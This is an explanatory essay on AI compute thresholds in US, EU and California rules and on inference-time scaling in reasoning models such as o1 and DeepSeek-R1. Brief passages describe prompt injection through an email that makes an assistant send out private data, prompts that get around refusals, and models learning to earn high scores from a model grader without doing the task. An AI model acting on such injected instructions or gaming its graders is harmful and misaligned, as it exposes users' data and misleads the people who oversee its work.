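OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its training compute, so outsiders had to estimate it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reported that estimates put GPT-4 above 10^25 FLOP, at least thirty times the figure for GPT-3. Estimates for Google's Gemini Ultra were also above 10^25 FLOP. Of the models available in the EU in July 2024, only Inflection-2, from a smaller American company, had an official figure above 10^25 FLOP.

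Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at peak speed. At 40% of peak, ten thousand A100s would take about three months to reach 10^25 operations. Very few organisations could assemble that many chips. Within eighteen months of GPT-4's release, lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento had written rules that singled out the largest training runs.

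### The argument for regulating frontier models

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the fullest reasoning for those rules, arguing that the most capable models needed rules of their own. Its 24 contributors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, and did not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale. Anderljung and colleagues were writing about the models that would come next, and did not think any existing model could do these things.

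They began with the problem that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly. They answered the objection that sudden jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring by saying that nobody knows in advance which measure of partial progress would give a reliable warning. If a model gets a calculation wrong, for example, a tester could give partial credit because the number is close or because the model made only one mistaken step, and the two measures would lead to different forecasts. Abilities can also grow after release. Users had discovered that models solve more problems when told to think step by step, and a model with a search engine or a calculator can do things it cannot do alone. A test on release day can therefore miss what people will be able to do with the model a year later.

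Developers also struggle to prevent harm once a model is in use. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. An attacker can hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it sends out the user's private data. Developers often can't tell good uses from bad ones, because a model that can write advertising copy can write propaganda just as well.

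The last problem was that models spread. Training the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars, but running them cost far less, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build one. This difference in cost became part of the case for regulation. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the parameters of LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. In March, Stanford researchers trained a LLaMA model on the outputs of an OpenAI model, a technique called distillation, to try to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. A thief could also steal a model's parameters before its developer released it.

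Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation had to start during development. They thought rules for particular uses, such as policing or power grids, would come too late, because a criminal with a copy of the model's parameters would ignore them. They proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report large projects, and enforce the standards, perhaps through licences. Developers would test each model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, and use the results to decide whether to release it.

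Such rules need a definition that developers can apply before there is a model to test. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 FLOP as one possible threshold, which was probably more compute than any training run had used up to then, and estimated that it would cost close to $100 million or more. With a clear number, small companies and university groups could also be sure that the rules did not apply to them.

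They made no firm recommendation and pointed out two weaknesses. Better algorithms would get more ability out of the same compute every year, so the threshold might have to be lowered by a formula. A developer could also publish a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP, which someone else could then train further. They acknowledged that the scheme relied partly on advanced models continuing to need large resources. If millions of people could build one, governments would have to put more effort into controlling how people used such models and defending against dangerous uses.

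### Three sets of rules

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and California's legislature passed the bill SB 1047 that summer. All three used training compute to decide which models to cover. The table gives the cost of reaching each compute threshold under the worked example's assumptions.

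| Rule | Line | Cost of reaching it | Main duties above the line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | $139 million | Report training plans, protection of the parameters and results of safety tests | Revoked by President Trump |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, maintain cybersecurity | In force |
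| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and a cost of $100 million | $139 million | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year | Vetoed in September 2024 |

The executive order mainly gave the government information. It did not require companies to run safety tests, only to report their results, but a company with no results to report would have looked irresponsible. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the 10^26 threshold. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, which Heim and Koessler were unsure about. Specialised biology tools depend more on data quality, and researchers know less about how they improve with compute. They also need only about a hundredth as much compute as general models, so a compute test might cover a large number of developers.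 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 order that uses classified benchmarking instead.

The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators would find such capabilities hard to judge directly, so Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the training data. The threshold therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the first argument. It had an immediate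 practical effect because it covered models already in use.

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The text, archived by the policy archive AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to models that met both the compute test and the cost test, with the cost calculated at average cloud prices. It also covered anyone who further trained such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

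The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such harm, which went much further than the executive order's reporting duties. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill, but a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, that kept the 10^26 threshold.

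### Where the numbers came from

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found that none of the official policies justified setting its compute threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 rather than at a larger or smaller number.

The timing and wording of the rules suggest some reasons for the thresholds. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested 10^26 operations three months before the executive order, as more than any model of the day had used, and Heim and Koessler read the order as an attempt to catch future models. That explains the rough size of the number, though it doesn't prove that the White House took it from the paper. The EU's threshold fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, because in mid-2024 the most advanced models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, were thought to lie between 10^25 and 10^26. SB 1047 combined the executive order's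 threshold with a dollar amount close to the cost of such a training run. None of these explanations is based on an experiment in which models became dangerous at a particular amount of compute.

The cost of reaching each threshold is also uncertain. Heim and Koessler estimated $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour per chip, which they called optimistic, and their totals also imply that the chips do useful work at more than 70% of their usual peak speed. The Olmo team measured 41%, so $19 million and $185 million are more realistic estimates. These assume that each chip performs 3 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly the speed of the real training runs in the background section.

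The difference would have mattered under SB 1047. If 10^26 operations cost $139 million, any model that met the compute threshold would also meet the $100 million cost threshold. If they cost $70 million, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $139 million run would cost less than $100 million after about a year, and from then on the cost threshold would determine which models the bill covered. The bill let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027, but the cost threshold would have changed only with inflation.

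### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that training compute was the best measure available for deciding which models needed further scrutiny, mainly because it tracks capability. More compute lowers a model's loss, models with lower loss tend to be better at useful tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails in a job that many people rely on.

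They accepted that each of these links is loose and called compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. In a hypothetical case where the correlation is 0.8 at each of the three steps and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only 0.51. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to attack a target and how well its owners defend it.

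Another advantage of compute is that anyone with the right records can calculate it as a single number, either from the model's design and training data or from how long the chips ran. Test scores are harder to use because there are many tests and they soon go out of date. A developer could also lower its score on a particular test to avoid regulation without making the model much less capable, whereas using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model.

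Counting compute still requires deciding what to include. A recital in the AI Act adds compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, but Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining. Researchers had fitted the scaling laws to pretraining, and fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. Other companies might also fine-tune the same model many times, and recounting each time would be impractical.

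Heim and Koessler recognised that a training compute threshold had a drawback, because techniques applied after pretraining could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They suggested that regulators could allow for later improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower. They expected pretraining to remain the main source of a model's ability and thought any change in this would be gradual.

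Compute can also be estimated before training starts, when capability tests are not yet possible. Large runs are so expensive that companies plan them carefully, so they can tell a regulator the approximate total in advance. Early notice matters most for security, because the parameters may be stolen if a developer waits for test results before protecting them.

Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the model or its data. This works less well for developers that own their chips, because no separate company tracks chip use and regulators would need access to the developer's own records.

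Finally, the cost of a training run rises with the compute it uses. A threshold of 10^26 operations therefore leaves out nearly every university and start-up, and a company that can pay for a run of that size can also pay for safety testing.

Heim and Koessler concluded that a compute threshold should work as a first filter. Crossing it should lead to reporting, testing and some precautions, such as better security. The test results should then determine which safeguards the model needs, and the developer should be able to drop any precautions that prove unnecessary. Other laws also use simple numbers as filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, without assuming that every large platform is harmful. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article,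 also recommends using compute as a filter and adds that the law needs a way to update the threshold.

### The dispute over compute and risk

Sara Hooker thought the rules gave compute more weight than the evidence supported. She led the research arm of Cohere, a company that develops language models, and had contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*. In a 2024 essay, she called compute thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Cohere drew on the essay for a policy paper, *The Limits of Thresholds*. The company had a commercial interest in where governments set the thresholds, but most of Hooker's evidence was public.

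She pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which had 176 billion. A growing number of large models scored below the best small one on a public leaderboard. Parameter counts are a poor guide to training compute, so these comparisons somewhat overstate her case. But newer models can also beat older ones that used more training compute, as LLaMA 13B beat GPT-3.

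Better data and algorithms help to explain this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that improvements in algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match the 10^26 FLOP models the White House had in mind in October 2023 with about a tenth of the compute, or 10^25 FLOP, by the spring of 2026.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, defended thresholds by arguing that the best language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in those models first. This is compatible with Hooker's evidence, because the largest runs can keep producing the most capable models while the compute needed for any given ability falls. In that case, a fixed threshold will still cover the newest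 models, but more and more of the abilities that once worried regulators will also be available in models below it.

Hooker also objected that the count left out the compute used at inference, which she thought could greatly change the risk. The rules also defined the calculation too loosely, so developers might find ways to report a lower number. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and to memorise more private data from their training material, but these harms already appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Since no model in use in mid-2024 had crossed the US threshold, Hooker thought governments should explain which future risks justified concentrating on models that did not yet exist.

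Another critique, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that a threshold gives companies one more reason to find ways of using less compute. That is true, but compute is so expensive that they already have a strong reason. If a company finds a more efficient method, it will probably use it whatever the law says. The threshold is more likely to affect a company planning a training run only slightly above it.

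Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to what a threshold is for. They described it as a filter for choosing which models a regulator examines, so later tests can correct its mistakes. In their view, a weak link between compute and risk would be a serious fault if regulators used the threshold to decide which models were dangerous.

This answers the objection only for harmless models that cross the line, whose developers have to do some extra work and can then show that the models are safe. A dangerous model below the line may go unnoticed until someone is hurt, because the threshold gives nobody a reason to test it. The European Commission can partly remedy this by adding models below the line, but it first has to learn that such a model deserves attention. The executive order let the Secretary of Commerce change its conditions, but its compute test had no similar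 procedure for adding individual models.

Hooker proposed a threshold that moves automatically to cover a fixed percentage of the models released each year, together with an index that combines several measures of risk. A moving threshold would not go out of date as quickly as a fixed one. But a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what other companies released in the same year. The index would have a similar problem if it included test results, which are not available before training.

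Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to revise the threshold, and saw reasons to move it in either direction. Regulators might lower it as algorithms improve, because less compute would then produce the same ability. They might raise it as chips get cheaper, because the rules would otherwise reach smaller companies, or if evidence showed that models just above the threshold pose little danger. They might have to weigh all of these reasons at once, and no formula based on compute alone can determine which matters most.

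### Rising costs and the number of companies to watch

Thresholds seemed practical in 2024 partly because so few companies could afford to cross them. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, by Ben Cottier and colleagues, covered 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. It estimated the cost of each final training run as the value lost by the chips and other hardware, plus electricity. By this measure, GPT-4 cost $40 million and Gemini Ultra $30 million. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average.

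By either method, the cost of training the largest models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. Training compute had grown faster, about fourfold a year, because a dollar bought more operations over time. If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, the most expensive run would cost about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027.

Competing was harder than the cost of a single run suggests, because a developer also needed access to the hardware. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the chips, servers and networking equipment used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the cost of the run. They concluded that only the best-funded organisations would be able to build frontier models. This would make the industry easier to regulate, since there would be only a few companies, all easy to find and able to pay for safety work. But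 Anderljung and colleagues had warned that governments would depend on the same few companies for technical expertise, and that the companies might use that position to shape the rules in their own favour.

The rising cost of building the best model hid a fall in the cost of any fixed amount of compute. If the number of operations per dollar keeps doubling every 2.1 years, a training run of 10^26 operations that costs $139 million will cost about $14 million seven years later, the same as the worked example's figure for a run at the EU's threshold.

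*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26. As of mid-2024, only a handful of models had exceeded the lower threshold, and none had been officially reported above the higher one. The paper also projected that the number of new models above each threshold would grow every year, which could strain regulators and bring more developers under the rules. Some of the increase would come from existing developers releasing more models, and these would be easier to oversee than the same number from new developers.

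## Late 2024 and 2025: reasoning models improve by computing longer

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) charted o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. One chart showed accuracy rising with more reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising as the trained model used more computation on each problem. The compute axes had no numbers and were logarithmic, so each equal step multiplied the compute by the same factor.

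GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems on average. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74%. It reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose the best of 1,000. The model's parameters and training compute were the same in all three cases. People who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not on some language tasks.

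### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason at length

OpenAI gave few details of how it trained o1, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a working method for training reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described an experimental model called R1-Zero and a finished one called R1. R1-Zero started as the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3 and learned by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to copy.

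Each training step used 32 questions whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 attempts at every question, each up to 32,768 tokens long. A program compared final answers in mathematics with the known ones and ran code on a set of tests. Attempts also earned a reward for keeping the reasoning and the answer in separate, marked parts.

The training program then compared each attempt with the others at the same question. It calculated an "advantage" from the attempt's reward, r:

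A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from them. The model therefore learns most from questions it can already solve some of the time.

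Finally, the program updated the parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable. To keep training stable, it limited how much any one attempt could change the model and penalised the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself, which the team replaced every 400 steps. An older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well an attempt will turn out. DeepSeek's method uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

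R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem, and voting among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. When the team doubled the length limit at step 8,200, accuracy and length both jumped. R1-Zero increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning.

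The pretrained model had probably learned some reasoning before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek found many answers generated by OpenAI models in the web pages it had used for pretraining, and said that the pretraining data included a large amount of reasoning in mathematics and code. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a pretrained model's existing abilities than that it can create them from nothing.

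R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the pretrained model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, after which it scored only 59.0% on AIME. Reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language raised the score to 74.0%, and further rounds of examples and reinforcement learning raised it to 79.8%. R1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored lower on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, with 78.8% compared to 88.1%.

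The method works best where a simple rule can identify a good answer. DeepSeek avoided using another model to score the reasoning tasks because, in large training runs, the model being trained learns to get high scores without doing the task well. No simple rule can identify good writing. Tests can check software, but they took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek-V3.

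### Four ways to spend compute on an answer

A longer chain of reasoning is one way to use more inference compute. By the 2N rule, generating ten times as many tokens takes about ten times the compute, plus the extra compute for attention over a longer text. Each new step can build on the earlier ones and correct mistakes in them.

A developer can also run many separate attempts in parallel and choose among them by vote or with a scoring program. A search combines the two approaches. The model writes several possible next steps, a checker scores each partial solution, and the software extends only the promising ones. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) traces this idea to game-playing programs. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined more than a hundred million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaGo played the harder game of Go at a superhuman level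 while examining far fewer positions, because one neural network proposed good moves and another evaluated the resulting positions.

In an agent loop, the model acts between stretches of reasoning. It writes a command, software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model reads next. The loop can bring in facts the model doesn't have, but the text grows with every step, and each step draws on all the earlier text. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the earlier text used as input totals almost five million tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, that input costs about $40 at the full rate and $1 at the rate for stored text.

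The method that uses the fewest tokens may not be the fastest. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 500 problems from the MATH set. They forced it to reason for between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens and compared the results with votes among the answers from shorter attempts. Longer chains of reasoning were more accurate for a given number of tokens, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. Batching probably explains this, since a chip can generate several attempts at once in little more time than one.

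### What repeated attempts can achieve

If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, it has a chance 1 − p of failing. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 18% in ten attempts, about 50% in 35 and 87% in 100. A model that nearly always fails can therefore become fairly reliable with a hundred times the inference compute, as long as the attempts are independent and someone can recognise a correct one.

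An average success rate can be misleading here. Suppose a model solves 2% of a set of problems on average, but has a 4% chance on each problem in one half and no chance on the rest. With a hundred attempts at each problem, it will solve 98% of the easier half and none of the others. That is 49% overall, compared with 87% if it had a 2% chance on every problem.

In 2024 Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested repeated sampling in *Large Language Monkeys*. They ran models up to thousands of times on problems from five benchmarks in mathematics and programming, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. When the share of problems solved was between about 20% and 80%, it typically rose in a fairly straight line against the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis, so each tenfold increase in attempts added a similar number of solved problems. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University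 of Oxford, discusses these results in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought.

A mix of easy and hard problems is enough to produce such a line, even if the model doesn't improve from one attempt to the next. If its success rates per attempt on a benchmark's problems are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from one in ten to one in ten thousand, each tenfold increase in attempts lets it solve about another third of the problems.

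OpenAI's results in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, show how much a model's score can depend on recognising which of its answers are correct. OpenAI gave a version of o1 further training in programming and entered it under the same rules as the human contestants, with 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and used tests and a scoring function to choose which to submit. It scored 213 points, close to the middle of the human field. Choosing submissions at random would have earned 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, without any selection, because the contest's own tests identified the correct programs.

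Few tasks have a perfect checker. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers. On average, 10,000 attempts will produce one correct answer and about a hundred wrong ones that the checker accepts, and making more attempts will not improve that ratio.

### When longer reasoning and more attempts do not help

Voting can make a model less accurate. If a model gives the right answer to a question in 40% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 45%, a vote among thousands of attempts will almost always be wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, whereas the same procedure had added nine points on AIME. On the biology questions, the score fell from 69.2% to 68.4%, a drop small enough to be chance.

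Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite experiments in which extra inference compute lowered accuracy even though the model's loss had improved. Repeated sampling needs varied answers, but ordinary training encourages a model to put most of its probability on one answer. If that answer is wrong, the model will repeat the same mistake many times. Training that directly rewards getting at least one correct answer in k attempts reduces this problem.

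Longer reasoning can also be wasteful. R1 generally uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones, but DeepSeek still found cases of "overthinking", where it reasoned too long about simple questions. This makes an answer more expensive, even if it doesn't reduce accuracy. Long chains of reasoning are also weaker because models have difficulty using very long texts well, according to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues.

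In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether the best way to use inference compute depends on a problem's difficulty. They used Google's PaLM 2-S* model on 500 test questions from the MATH set. To measure difficulty, they had the model attempt each question 2,048 times, then sorted the questions into five groups by its success rate. They trained one version of the model to revise its own answers and another to judge each step of a solution.

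On easier questions, having the model revise one answer several times usually worked better, since its first attempt was often nearly right. Harder questions tended to need different approaches, so separate attempts or a search worked better. Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty gave the same accuracy as picking the best of many attempts, with about a quarter of the compute. However, that figure excludes the compute for the 2,048 attempts used to measure difficulty. A real service would need a less compute-intensive way to tell which questions are hard.

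The checker also matters. Snell and colleagues first trained one on a public collection of solutions written by GPT-4, but found that PaLM 2 could easily get high scores from it with wrong answers. They replaced it with one trained on PaLM 2's own attempts. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) similarly concluded that the best way to use inference compute depends on the checker, the model and the question, so developers can't assume that a method that works with one model will work equally well with another.

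### Trading training for inference

Snell and colleagues also compared their model with one about fourteen times larger, giving both the same total compute for training and use. If both train on X tokens and the larger model later produces Y tokens, the larger model uses 14 × (6NX + 2NY) FLOP, where N is the size of the smaller one. The smaller model saves compute in training and can spend it on longer or repeated answers. Setting the totals equal shows that for each token the larger model produces, the smaller one can produce

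14 + 39 × X / Y

If the larger model produces a tenth as many tokens as it trained on, the smaller one can use 404 tokens for every token the larger one produces. If the larger model produces ten times as many tokens as it trained on, the smaller one can use only 18. Extra inference is therefore most useful for a model that people will rarely use, while a larger training run makes more sense for one with millions of users.

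With the same total compute, the smaller model often did better than the larger one on easy and intermediate questions. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little and the larger model did better. Snell and colleagues gave the larger model only one attempt at each question, so the comparison doesn't show how well it could have done with more inference.

Researchers had studied this trade-off before reasoning models appeared. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) collected results from language models, image recognition and games, and estimated how far each technique could trade training compute against inference compute. The table converts its estimates from powers of ten.

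| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Searching more moves in the board game Hex | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Removing parameters that matter little | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Repeated attempts, with answers that are cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Repeated attempts, with only a few answers checked | 10-fold | 28-fold |

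Villalobos and Atkinson expected that, for most language tasks, 10 to 100 times more inference compute could replace about a tenfold increase in training compute. For tasks that involve a chain of reasoning or break into easier parts, they thought 100 to 1,000 times more inference could replace a hundredfold increase in training compute, about the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a later essay by Ord, sums up the earlier research as showing that ten times more inference often helps as much as three to ten times more pretraining.

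Reasoning models have given some support to these estimates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, compared models by training compute in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a model in one group needed 111,300 inference tokens, while one with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, or fourteen times as many. The difference in total FLOP is probably smaller, because a model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters and so uses fewer FLOP per token.

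Training and inference compute can substitute for each other only within limits. Reasoning for longer does not give a model a fact it never learned, so Villalobos and Atkinson excluded tasks that depend on specific knowledge or on narrow skills such as rhyming. They also thought that combining techniques would rarely save more than a factor of 100 to 1,000, because many work in the same way. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* likewise puts the useful range at a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that range, each further increase in one kind of compute replaces less of the other.

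The largest estimate in the table is also the least certain, because Villalobos and Atkinson had to extend their fitted curve over twice the range of their data to reach it. On an easier set of mathematics problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping even when every answer could be checked. But Villalobos and Atkinson listed hacking as one important task in which checking might be easy, since an attacker can often tell at once whether an attack has worked.

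They also expected companies to give the public versions of their models that used little inference, because serving millions of people is expensive, and to keep more capable versions for internal research or a few customers. Safety researchers could use the same approach to study abilities before they became cheap. For regulators, this meant that the public version of a model might reveal little about what its developer could do with it.

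### Straight lines and exponential costs

Ord thought that many people had misread the charts for o1, which plot compute on a logarithmic axis. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute required, rather than adding a fixed amount as it would on an ordinary axis. For example, if accuracy rises in a straight line from 20% to 80% as compute increases a hundredfold, each ten-point gain multiplies the compute by about 2.2.

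Such costs are typical of brute force, in which a system tries the same problem again and again. Brown and colleagues used this method, and Ord pointed out that their charts looked much like OpenAI's. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but said OpenAI's published data could not show how much better.

His main example was o3, the successor to o1, on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. OpenAI's best result rose from 32% with o1 to 88% with o3 within a few months. But at its highest setting, o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as o1 at its lowest, and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this test and never ran the two models at the same cost. In April 2025 the organisers of the test raised their estimate for o3's lower setting from $20 to $200 per puzzle. Ord (2025) presumed that the cost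 at the highest setting had risen to $30,000.

In his January essay, Ord assumed that better algorithms and cheaper chips would together cut costs about fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold difference in cost would disappear in about five years, so he described o3's result as a preview of what would be affordable in 2030.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling faster, by roughly five to ten times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach a score of about 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year. At five to ten times a year, a thousandfold difference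 in cost would disappear in three to four years. Epoch AI cautioned that the real decline may be slower, because small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to perform better on benchmarks than in other work.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, another reply, posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that logarithmic returns probably limit widespread use, but suggests that a single $100,000 query could be worthwhile if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not. The post leaves open whether such thresholds exist.

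Ord's basic point survives these replies, because at any given time the next improvement from longer reasoning still costs several times as much as the last. Falling prices make today's most expensive results affordable later, so the high cost mainly affects who can get them first. A company or government with enough money may be able to use an ability years before most people can.

### How far reinforcement learning can scale

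In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reached a more pessimistic estimate by comparing the slope of the inference chart with that of the other o1 chart, which showed gains from reinforcement learning. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, but the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much compute.

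Later models gave similar results. In OpenAI's training curves for o1 and o3, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as the amount of reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. o3, which had ten times as much of this training as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to perform equally well.

Ord also argued that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from making long answers useful. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with Sonnet 3.6, from which it was probably built. Sonnet 3.7 was somewhat better at the same answer length, but it improved much more when it used about thirty times as many tokens. Most of the gain therefore made every answer more expensive.

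The early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra compute because companies had started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to the compute used in pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total by only 9%. Once it equals pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord concluded that after one or two more tenfold increases, companies would have to rely mainly on longer and more expensive answers for further gains.

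Epoch AI agreed that inference was often the more efficient place to add compute, but thought the evidence was too thin for firm conclusions about reinforcement learning. Ord had taken his slopes from a few points on charts with no absolute numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget. Epoch AI pointed to a study in which a newer training recipe, Scaled RL, improved more than twice as steeply as the method DeepSeek had used for R1. If that held for the largest models, Ord's factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100. The study shows that the slope can change, but it used far less compute than OpenAI did for o1 and o3, so the slope for the leading models remains unknown.

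Even if Ord is right about the returns, the growth of reinforcement learning affects how regulators should count training compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total. Ord's estimate for the first reasoning models is the same. If xAI's chart is accurate, their rule would leave out about half of the compute used to train Grok 4.

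## 2025 and 2026: capability gets cheaper while total spending grows

During 2025 and 2026, the cost of reaching a given level of capability fell quickly, yet the leading companies spent more on compute than ever. Falling costs let more people build or use a dangerous model, even as the extra spending helps a few companies stay ahead.

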